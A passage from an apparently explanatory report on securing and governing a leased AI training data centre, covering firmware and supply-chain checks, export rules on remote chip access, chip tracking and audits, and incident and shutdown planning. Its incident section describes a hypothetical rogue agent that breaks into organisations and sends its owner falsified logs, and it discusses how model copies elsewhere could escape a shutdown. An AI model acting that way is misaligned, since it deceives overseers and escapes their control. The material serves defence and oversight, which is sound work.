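Guo and Tomlinson list several known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and memory errors. An attacker can use a controller to reach the server and alter its UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. They can hide the altered code on a disk or in a chip on the motherboard.

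A customer who rents a whole server, without the cloud provider's software between them and the hardware, may have enough control to alter its firmware. The next customer would inherit the altered server. The cloud provider should therefore wipe the server's disks and compare all of its firmware with known good copies before each new lease.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", a term for systems that can control everything else. Administrators should reach it only through monitored computers, and two people should approve any firmware change that affects many servers. The provider should install updates on a few racks first, because a malicious or faulty update sent to every controller at once could disable the whole cluster.

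### Checking hardware from delivery to disposal

An attacker can also alter equipment before it arrives. Guo and Tomlinson blame high demand and short product cycles for a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. Buyers have limited power to demand better security because few companies make the most important parts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes that the US Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage the use of components from China.

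| Stage | What to check | Who should do it in the leased hall |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Serial numbers, seals, firmware signatures on every machine; X-ray and electrical tests on a sample | Cloud provider, with the tenant's witness for sensitive work |
| Service | Firmware against a known good copy; unexpected devices; every replacement part | Cloud provider for servers, colocation operator for the room |
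| Disposal | Serial numbers, records of who held each part, proof of destruction | Cloud provider |

The SL5 draft would have the buyer test a sample of GPUs at delivery to check whether each one keeps the server out of its protected memory, proves its identity correctly and rejects unsigned firmware. If 1 per cent of 10,000 GPUs were faulty or altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If an attacker had altered only one GPU, the chance would be 3 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to find a bad batch but not a single targeted implant. Software can check firmware signatures on every machine, so the buyer has no reason to check only a sample of them.

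The checks should extend beyond the servers. At SL3, RAND expects the developer to monitor the supply chain for everything, including the air conditioners, because a cooling unit with a hidden radio could send data across an air gap.

Once the site is running, replacement parts become the main source of new hardware. At a rate of 28 repairs in a 12-day run, technicians would fit more than 800 parts a year. Each one needs the same firmware check as a new delivery, or an attacker could wait for a part to fail and tamper with its replacement. RAND also recommends frequently comparing the system with a "gold image", a known good copy of it.

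Operators also have to distinguish tampering from the silent errors of faulty chips. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers altered GPU memory and made a model much less accurate. Repeating a sample of the calculations on different servers can reveal wrong results, but not whether tampering or a faulty chip caused them.

When a server is retired, the biggest danger is a disk with an old checkpoint on it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for storing the hardware securely, recording who has held it, and destroying it. Manufacturers often want faulty parts back under warranty, so the purchase contract should let the owner keep the disks.

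Another recommendation on the same list is to keep camera footage and access logs for 90 days. If a thief needs 93 days to copy a model at 1 megabit a second, footage of the person who planted the device will be gone before the copy is finished. A site with such a bandwidth limit should keep its records for at least a year.

### Confidential computing on current GPUs

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network link, but a GPU has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anthropic explains in a paper on running models confidentially that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for large models. With confidential computing, the hardware decrypts the weights inside a protected area, and the developer releases the key only after the hardware has proved its identity and which software it is running.

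In our leased hall, this would protect the weights from a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who had taken over the server's operating system. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026) is draft guidance on using the technology for cloud workloads.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation in the GB200, the protected area depends partly on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may also get past the GPU's. They want the GPU to control its own memory, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. They also warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations into a program that leaks the weights. One defence is to merge many operations into a few larger ones and check each for leaks.

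Commercial threat models also leave out physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could then make an unprotected NVIDIA GPU appear to be protected. The attack requires someone to open the server, so locked cages and two-person access remain necessary even if every GPU uses confidential computing.

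### Scope and status of the main documents

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Published report | Theft of model weights from AI companies | Sabotage; theft of code and training data |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Version 0.1, March 2026 | SL5 measures that take years to prepare | Most ordinary controls |
| Guo and Tomlinson (NIST SP 800-239) | Public draft, July 2026; comments closed on 25 September | The computing environment | Perimeter, building, OT, supply chain and staff, which NIST leaves to parallel work |
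| Foundation for American Innovation | Published analysis, February 2026 | Gaps in existing standards for training sites with one owner and one tenant | Shared sites; sites that run finished models |
| RAND, August 2026 | Published design | SL5 sites that only run finished models | Training |

Guo and Tomlinson list 14 threats and challenges. Several affect any computing centre, such as malicious insiders, compromised firmware and attacks that overload a service. Others are more specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, customers who copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions, and training runs that cross public networks between sites. The list includes supply chains and insiders, but the draft gives owners no plan for securing doors, protecting cooling controls or vetting.

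General security standards don't adequately protect AI training clusters, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. They rely on the operator being able to inspect traffic at certain points in the network, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between GPUs at very high speed, over links that have no such points. The standards also include too little on protecting checkpoints. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing standard, as the SL5 draft does. Its analysis assumes a single owner, so it doesn't settle who would be responsible for each measure in our leased hall.

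RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 site for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND considers such sites possible with existing technology, which seems to conflict with the draft's criticisms of current GPUs. This may be because RAND's site has fixed software, few connections and very restricted access, whereas researchers who train models often need to change their code. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

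None of these documents binds a private company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't specify a security level. A tenant who wants SL3 or higher should write the individual measures into the lease and state which version of any draft the lease relies on. Both drafts are likely to change, so a builder should check for newer versions before finalising the plans.

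### Cost and the speed of research

The SL5 draft does not estimate the cost of its measures, but some costs are easy to estimate for the example site. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 idle GPUs cost $20,000 an hour. If a bug stops the training job for six hours while staff test and sign the fix, the delay costs $120,000. A developer could save much of that by preparing signed tools for common faults in advance.

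The effect on researchers is harder to measure. They would work in secure rooms without phones, follow stricter rules for code and wait for checks on outside data. Some might leave for a competitor with fewer rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that staying productive under SL5 would take unprecedented coordination. It also predicts that, without a change of course, AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

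The task force proposes preparing early and postponing the most disruptive rules. It wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. An owner could build the secure room now, run it at SL3 and add the remaining restrictions when a tenant's model needs them. According to MATS, an AI research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. These may show how much the rules slow people down.

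Owners also have to decide which measures are worth the effort. In *Applying STPA*, Comer and Young (2026) used a safety-engineering method to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a state attacker. The method starts with the losses the owner wants to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. They found that using it to consider what users need helped settle arguments about security, but that accurate results required subject experts and a skilled facilitator.

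### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues name three open questions that could change the whole design: whether private vetting can ever be good enough, whether software can reliably detect data designed to manipulate a model, and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

An appendix raises further practical questions about how low the outgoing limit should be, whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, and whether GPUs with the required protections will be available in time. Separate secure rooms may also need their own power, cooling and fire protection. For a 10,000-GPU site, requiring separate buildings would be by far the most expensive outcome, because the owner might have to move an enclave already installed in a shared building.

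The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms, and the appendix includes the question of whether that gives any real assurance. It probably gives little to anyone outside the company, because a security chief whose employer has already paid for the building will be under pressure to approve it.

Staff monitoring also raises legal problems. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois allow, and they have no settled way to screen people who aren't US citizens. A developer with an international research team could lose access to some of its best people.

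### What cannot be added later

| Measure | Adding it after construction | What to do before opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-controlled memory protection | Impossible on installed chips | Give chip makers the requirements years before purchase |
| Secure room with continuous shielding | Requires emptying most of the hall | Build the shell first and keep openings few |
| Shielded racks | Requires stopping and probably moving every GPU | Allow for their weight, size and pipe fittings |
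| Enclave in one building | Difficult if the cluster already spans several | Put all GPUs for one job in the same building |
| Vetted staff | Possible, but slow | Start screening well before the first sensitive job |
| Outgoing data limit | Fairly easy if there is only one exit | Bring all outside links into one room |
| Two-person approval and signed code | Mostly a matter of software and staff time | Practise with less sensitive models |

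The first row matters most for anyone buying GPUs now. Chip makers must add these protections before they finish a chip's design, and a buyer of 10,000 GPUs is too small to influence the design alone. Several buyers could ask for the same features together, or a government could make them a condition of its contracts.

Our leased hall could reach SL3 without major building work if all three companies cooperated. The cloud provider could limit outgoing data and improve firmware checks, and the colocation operator could install a cage and sweep for hidden devices. A tenant who expects to need SL5 should look for a new building, because the colocation operator is unlikely to interrupt service to its other customers to put shielding in the walls.

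## Vetting customers and keeping track of chips

Guards and locked cages don't stop a customer from misusing rented GPUs remotely from another country. The provider's best chance to prevent this is before it signs the contract. Once a GPU leaves the building, the provider no longer has any say over what its new owner does with it.

### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes giving cloud providers a formal role in AI regulation. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records for regulators, verify their customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who break the rules. Many developers rent their GPUs, and providers already collect much of the necessary information to bill them.

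The US Commerce Department had proposed something similar in January 2024. Its rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Export law introduced a duty to look into customers in November 2026, but this duty depends on where a customer's owners are based, not on how dangerous the customer's model might be.

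### The US rule on renting out chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A 2023 rule also barred suppliers from sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Chinese companies still seemed able to rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers.

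The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability that the data centre gives such access.

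The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by bit length. An H100 scores about 16,000 and a GB200 GPU about 40,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s or 300 GB200 GPUs, which fill just over four racks. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives the figure of 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the European training threshold, so this rule applies to much smaller customers than the AI laws do.

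The limit covers the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose connections let them operate as a single pool. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and stay within the limit with each. If it then connected all the GPUs for one training run, the bureau could argue that the sites had become linked, but each provider would have known only about the 700 GPUs it rented out.

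Even after the chips are installed, a data centre's owner or operator has to apply for a licence if it starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing to restricted companies. Those already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to apply. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, as long as the supplier files a report.

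| Location of the example site | Licence to bring in the GPUs | Licence to rent over 750 H100s to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, because there is no export | Apparently not under this rule |
| Germany | Not because of the destination | Yes |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its parent has a US headquarters, with monthly reports | Yes |
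| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved companies take part | Yes |

Only some chips can still be exported to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January policy, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets officials consider these sales case by case. It caps their volume and requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment. NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, is the most advanced chip allowed, but NVIDIA has stopped selling it to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chinese customers can't buy Blackwell chips such as the GB200.

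The new rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If so, a foreign provider that has rented 6,000 of our 10,000 GPUs to one Chinese customer may have caused a violation years ago. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

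### The end of the approved-data-centre route

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User authorisation. BIS would vet an overseas data centre once, and suppliers could then ship chips there without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, the conditions included a thorough review of physical security and cybersecurity, followed by regular reporting. The owner could move chips within the country only to another of its own authorised sites. Companies in the wider validated-user programme also had to accept visits from US officials.

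In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and split the approved-data-centre route into a universal and a national version. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it and removed the approved-data-centre route, according to both Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), although people often call the May 2025 announcement the repeal. Older guides that recommend applying for the route are out of date.

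For security, this looks like a step backwards. A Malaysian company building the example site must now apply for ordinary licences, while an American company next door is exempt because of where it is headquartered and what it reports, not how well it protects its site. A tenant can still write the old conditions into a lease by asking for a security review before the GPUs arrive, regular reports afterwards, and a ban on moving chips to an unapproved site.

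### Vetting a customer who wants 2,000 GPUs

Suppose our leased hall is in Germany and a company registered in Singapore asks the cloud provider for 2,000 H100s for 90 days. Together, those chips have 32 million units of processing performance, more than two and a half times the limit. The provider should complete the first four steps in the table before it reserves any machines.

| Step | What the provider does | Reason to stop |
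|---|---|---|
| Identify the owner | Traces ownership to named people and finds the ultimate parent's headquarters | The chart ends in a company that won't name its owners |
| Check lists | Compares the company, owners and directors with sanctions and export lists | A match that the customer can't explain |
| Ask the purpose | Gets a written description of the job, its size and who will receive the model | The job makes no sense for that business |
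| Set contract limits | Caps the number of GPUs, bans resale and requires notice of new owners or uses | The customer wants to resell capacity anonymously |
| Watch for changes | Repeats the checks and looks at payments, logins and requests for more GPUs | An unknown company starts paying the bills |
| Refuse or report | Declines, applies for a licence, or takes the evidence to the authorities | – |

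Ownership is the hardest part to check. If the Singapore company's parent is in Shenzhen, the rule treats it like a Chinese company. Control counts as well as shares, so the provider should ask who appoints the directors and who lends the money. Another BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule, would extend restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by companies on certain US lists. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that the listed companies' shares are added together, so two with 30 per cent each would be enough. BIS has since extended the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. A 90-day lease signed in December 2026 would still be running then, so the provider should apply the 50 per cent test now.

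The provider also has to check whom its customer is working for, because a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners still counts if it trains models for a Chinese one. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computation and whether an intermediary is involved. A good place to record the answers is the written estimate of the training run, which the provider needs anyway to judge whether AI laws apply.

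The contract must give the provider the right to suspend the account and to share records with the authorities. Without these rights, a provider that acted on a prohibited use it had discovered could face a claim for damages.

If the customer has a Chinese parent, the provider can apply for a licence or offer fewer than 750 GPUs, as long as the customer isn't on another list. If the customer refuses to answer, the provider should turn it away, partly for its own sake. Chip suppliers must now ask foreign data centres about their customer checks, and if a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A provider that skips the checks may therefore be unable to buy more GPUs.

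### What billing and hardware data reveal

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can use its billing and hardware records to tell how much computation a job used and roughly what type of job it was, without reading the code, data or weights.

The amount of computing is easier to establish than whom the model is for. Renting 2,000 H100s for 90 days comes to 4.3 million GPU-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is at most 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 6 × 10^24 at 40 per cent utilisation. The invoice shows that the customer could have passed the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and the utilisation record suggests that it probably didn't. The provider can't tell from either record whom the model is for. A job for a German hospital and one for a Chinese arms maker can produce identical readings, so hardware data can't replace the ownership check.

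Customers have good reasons to object even to this much monitoring. A competitor who knew the size and length of a training run could work out how much the developer is spending and when its next model may be ready. The provider may itself be a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out GPUs and also develop models. The checks also collect personal data, such as directors' passports and employees' login times. Honest customers who dislike the questions may choose a provider that asks fewer.

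The provider can meet most of the first two objections by restricting the records to a compliance team that has no contact with sales or model development. That team needs daily totals, not second-by-second traces, and can delete them after the legal retention period. The provider also has no reason to put a customer with eight GPUs through the full procedure. The risk of losing customers is harder to address voluntarily, which is an argument for a legal duty on every provider.

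Belfield describes a less intrusive check for regulators. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. The check would work best for GPUs that the provider has declared idle, since a slow response from a GPU on a declared job proves very little.

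### Serial numbers from delivery to disposal

Belfield also proposes an international registry that would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record who has held it. Current records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known.

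At the example site, the owner can keep its own registry, but it should compare each entry with a record that somebody else holds.

| Event | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Serial number of every GPU, server and tray | The manufacturer's shipping list |
| Installation | Rack and slot | The identity that the GPU itself reports |
| Repair | Part removed, part fitted, technician | The failure log in the cluster software |
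| Return to the manufacturer | Serial number, seal and courier | The manufacturer's confirmation that the part arrived |
| Storage of spares | Shelf and date | A monthly count by someone outside the repair team |
| Sale or disposal | Buyer, or proof of destruction | The buyer's licence and import papers |

The returns process is the easiest one for a thief to exploit. A technician can report a working GPU as faulty, replace it with a spare and sell the original. With more than 800 replacement parts a year, one extra failure a month would be hard to notice in the statistics, but a monthly comparison of the data centre's return records with the manufacturer's list of parts received would reveal it.

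Selling old GPUs needs as much care as buying new ones. A sale to a foreign buyer may need an export licence, and so may a sale between two companies in the same foreign country. Outside records of GPUs may improve, at least in Malaysia, where the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

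greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the example site is in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. If a GPU responds over fibre in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of the server. A GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond. That raises the limit to 750 kilometres, which still rules out China.

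A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a quick response is good evidence that the key is nearby. A slow response is weak evidence that it's far away, because the network may just be busy. If someone extracts the key, they can leave a small computer in Malaysia to respond for a GPU in China. The method can't distinguish neighbouring buildings, since a kilometre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond. A GPU on an air-gapped network, such as the one in the SL5 draft, can't respond to an outside server, so a site with that level of security would need an inspector in the hall.

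### Bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The options include inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chip locations for US government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that no workable method exists, although software that reports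 a location is easier to deceive than a check based on measured signal delay.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can rearrange the evidence. The objection is sound, but the department could address it by auditing at random times.

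In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland reported on 4 December that Congress still had to pass the package. A provider negotiating a long lease should include a clause that lets it add location checks later.

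### Two smuggling cases

In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against a group accused of smuggling NVIDIA GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, the group shipped 400 A100s, an older model, between October 2024 and January 2025, as many GPUs as 50 of the example site's servers hold. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten HPE supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The department described false paperwork and nearly $3.9 million in payments from China, but did not say in its announcement what had first alerted investigators.

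The alleged buyer was a front company in Florida called Janford Realtor, which had never handled a property deal. A seller who asked why an estate agent needed hundreds of data-centre GPUs would have had grounds to refuse the order.

In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, which cited NBC. They alleged that the group had set out non-working dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. Whether or not this happened, dummy servers would easily fool an inspector who only counts boxes.

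Insiders may be better placed than inspectors to notice such a scheme. A bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

### Auditing 10,000 GPUs

A random sample can reveal missing GPUs in the same way as it reveals altered ones at delivery. If 1 per cent are missing, each randomly chosen serial number has a 99 per cent chance of belonging to a GPU that is still there. The chance that a sample finds at least one missing GPU is therefore about

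1 − 0.99^(number inspected)

This reaches 95 per cent at 299. For a site with 10,000 GPUs, the exact figure is 294, because the auditor never picks the same GPU twice, so 300 is a convenient round number. Smaller losses are much harder to detect.

| GPUs missing | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
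| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Repeating the audit raises the chance of detecting missing GPUs. If ten stay missing, four audits in a year, each with a fresh sample of 300, have a 70 per cent chance of detecting that at least one is gone.

The auditor must choose a sample from the list of serial numbers and then look for those GPUs. Picking 300 GPUs in the hall and checking them against the list would never reveal a missing one, because every GPU picked would be there. The auditor should also get the full list before choosing the sample, so that nobody can delete the entry for a missing GPU, and should compare that list with the manufacturer's shipping list.

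Choosing 300 GPUs individually is more likely to reveal the theft of whole servers than choosing 38 servers and checking all eight GPUs in each, which gives 304. If 13 of the 1,250 servers are gone, a sample of 38 has only a one-in-three chance of including any of them, and the auditor would need about 260 for a 95 per cent chance. The 300 individually chosen GPUs will be spread over about 270 servers, although checking them takes longer because it involves a lot more walking.

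At each slot, the auditor should check that the machine is physically there and have the GPU sign a new random number. A dummy server would fail this test. Opening every server would interrupt the training job, so the auditor can open only the servers that return a wrong answer and a few others chosen at random. No hardware should enter or leave the building until the audit ends, because the owner could otherwise fill the gaps with GPUs borrowed from another site.

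A perfect result shows only that the check would probably have detected a loss of 100 or more GPUs. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing is missing. It also can't show who used the GPUs last month, or whether the site has extra ones that were never on the list. The 200 GPUs in the spare trays need a separate count.

One missing GPU in the sample is enough reason to count every GPU in the data centre. The best estimate would be that about 33 are missing, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 180.

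## Handling incidents and shutting the site down

If an audit finds a GPU missing, the owner has time to count the rest, but a burst coolant pipe or an intruder in the management network needs action within minutes. The right first step for one of these emergencies can make the other worse. Night-shift staff need to know in advance who decides and what to do if that person doesn't answer the phone.

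### Four incidents and their first actions

| Incident | Who decides | What to isolate first | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant failure | Colocation operator's shift engineer | The failed hall or cooling zone | Alarm history, controller programs, the broken part |
| Intrusion | Cloud provider, or colocation operator for power and cooling controls | Management network and remote maintenance links | Memory contents, firmware, login records |
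| Suspected theft of weights | Developer | Every outgoing link, and the doors | Traffic records, camera footage, disk inventory |
| AI system acting outside its permitted scope | Developer | The system's credentials, tools and network access | Its weights, instructions and actions |

In a plant failure, the engineer may have only minutes before the hall overheats, so the lease should let them reduce the load without asking the tenant. The engineer should copy the controllers' programs before anyone reloads them, in case an attacker caused the failure.

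After an intrusion, it is usually better to disconnect the servers from the network but leave them powered on until an investigator has copied their memory, because switching them off erases whatever the intruder left there. Isolating the management network also cuts off the administrators, so some of them will have to work in the data hall.

Training doesn't necessarily have to stop when a theft is suspected. Almost all the traffic between GPUs stays inside the building, so the provider can close the outside links while the job continues. Nobody should remove a disk, and someone should stop the automatic deletion of camera footage.

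Stopping an AI system's program is not enough if the system has created accounts elsewhere. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical agent that runs in leased colocation space, breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends its owner falsified logs. Investigators should therefore compare the system's logs with records it can't alter, such as those from separate network equipment or the organisations it contacted.

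The contract should let the cloud provider act alone in both theft and AI incidents if it can't reach the developer within a set time.

### What a stopped hour costs

At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for the example site, the cost of a stop is

cost = 10,000 × $2 × (hours stopped + hours of work to repeat)

This comes to $20,000 an hour or $480,000 a day. Contract prices vary, and at $4 every figure in the table would double.

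| Example | GPUs stopped for | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant failure, with a quick repair | 6 hours | $120,000 |
| Intrusion, with a firmware check on every server | 3 days | $1.44 million |
| Suspected theft, with training still running | 0 | Investigation only |
| AI incident, with a false alarm | 70 minutes | $23,000 |
| AI incident, with major repairs to security | 11 days | $5.3 million |

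The durations are illustrative, except for the 11 days, which is how long OpenAI paused training in September.

The false alarm follows a rule that OpenAI introduced in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they then need an hour to clear the alarm and ten minutes to restart the job, the example site loses about $23,000. One such alarm a week would cost 0.7 per cent of the site's annual rental value, which seems reasonable.

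OpenAI estimates that monitoring AI agents adds 20 per cent to the computation the agents use. If every GPU at the example site ran or monitored AI agents, about 1,670 of the 10,000 would be used for monitoring.

In the hour between the first concern and the pause, someone could also copy a 1-terabyte model 45 times over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The 30-minute rule is therefore much safer at a site that limits outgoing data.

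### An orderly shutdown

For the GB200 version, an orderly shutdown might go as follows.

1. **Stop new jobs.** The cloud provider closes the queue and warns the tenants.
2. **Save and secure a checkpoint.** With storage sized for all 139 racks, saving takes about 20 seconds. The developer tests that the file opens and records a checksum, a short code that reveals later changes. After a plant failure, the developer should also send a copy off-site. After a suspected theft or an AI incident, the checkpoint should stay in the locked storage room with the outside links closed.
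3. **Reduce the load.** To avoid a sudden drop when the job ends, the operator can first lower the GPUs' power limits from 1,200 to about 800 watts in eight steps of half a megawatt. A filler program like Meta's can then hold roughly that level while the job ends. Switching the filler off in seven racks at a time, once a minute, takes another 20 minutes. The utility may accept a faster rate.
4. **Keep the cooling running.** Pumps and outdoor fans stay on until the coolant returning from the racks has stopped getting cooler.
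5. **Cut the power.** Staff shut down the operating systems, again in groups, then open the breakers that feed the racks. A server that is merely switched off still powers its management controller, through which someone could restart it. Staff must also stop the batteries and generators from taking over. They then padlock the breakers, and two companies each hold a key. Door locks, cameras and fire detection need a separate supply.
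6. **Control the restart.** Whoever ordered the stop approves the restart in writing. Staff start the cooling first, then a few racks, and check their firmware before adding the rest. If an intruder may have altered recent checkpoints, the developer resumes from an older one.

A practised crew could probably finish the first five steps in about an hour. An operator should time them in a drill, because the estimate assumes administrators can still control the software.

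### An emergency power cut

An emergency power-off button disconnects a hall from the grid and its batteries within seconds. It is the right choice if someone is touching a live conductor or if firefighters need the power off.

With a checkpoint every 14 minutes, a sudden shutdown loses seven minutes of training work on average, worth about $2,300. The larger risks are that the grid loses up to 22 megawatts of demand at once, half-written files become unreadable, and evidence in memory disappears. If the pumps stop too, hot coolant stays next to the chips. Some hardware may not restart. If 1 per cent of the GPUs failed, technicians would have 100 to replace, compared with two or three parts on a normal day.

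If the utility cuts the power, the site doesn't shut down immediately because its backup power takes over. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the example site had a day's fuel, the model could keep running for a day after the utility cut the line.

### Copies in other buildings

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with 16 H100s between them can hold one copy of a 1-terabyte model. The H100 version of the site could hold 625 copies. Shutting the site down would stop all of them, but it would not affect a copy on two servers in another city, which would draw about 20 kilowatts. If the weights were reduced to 4 bits, four GPUs could hold a copy.

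If the developer sends a checkpoint off-site every day, closing the building leaves a usable model elsewhere. An order to stop a model should therefore list its backups, its customers' copies and any fine-tuned versions.

Colgan and colleagues accept this limit. They think cutting the power is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and unlikely to work against one that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Stopping a model during training is easier, because the model usually exists only in the cluster and a few checkpoints.

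### OpenAI's training pauses

In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra, and a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety.

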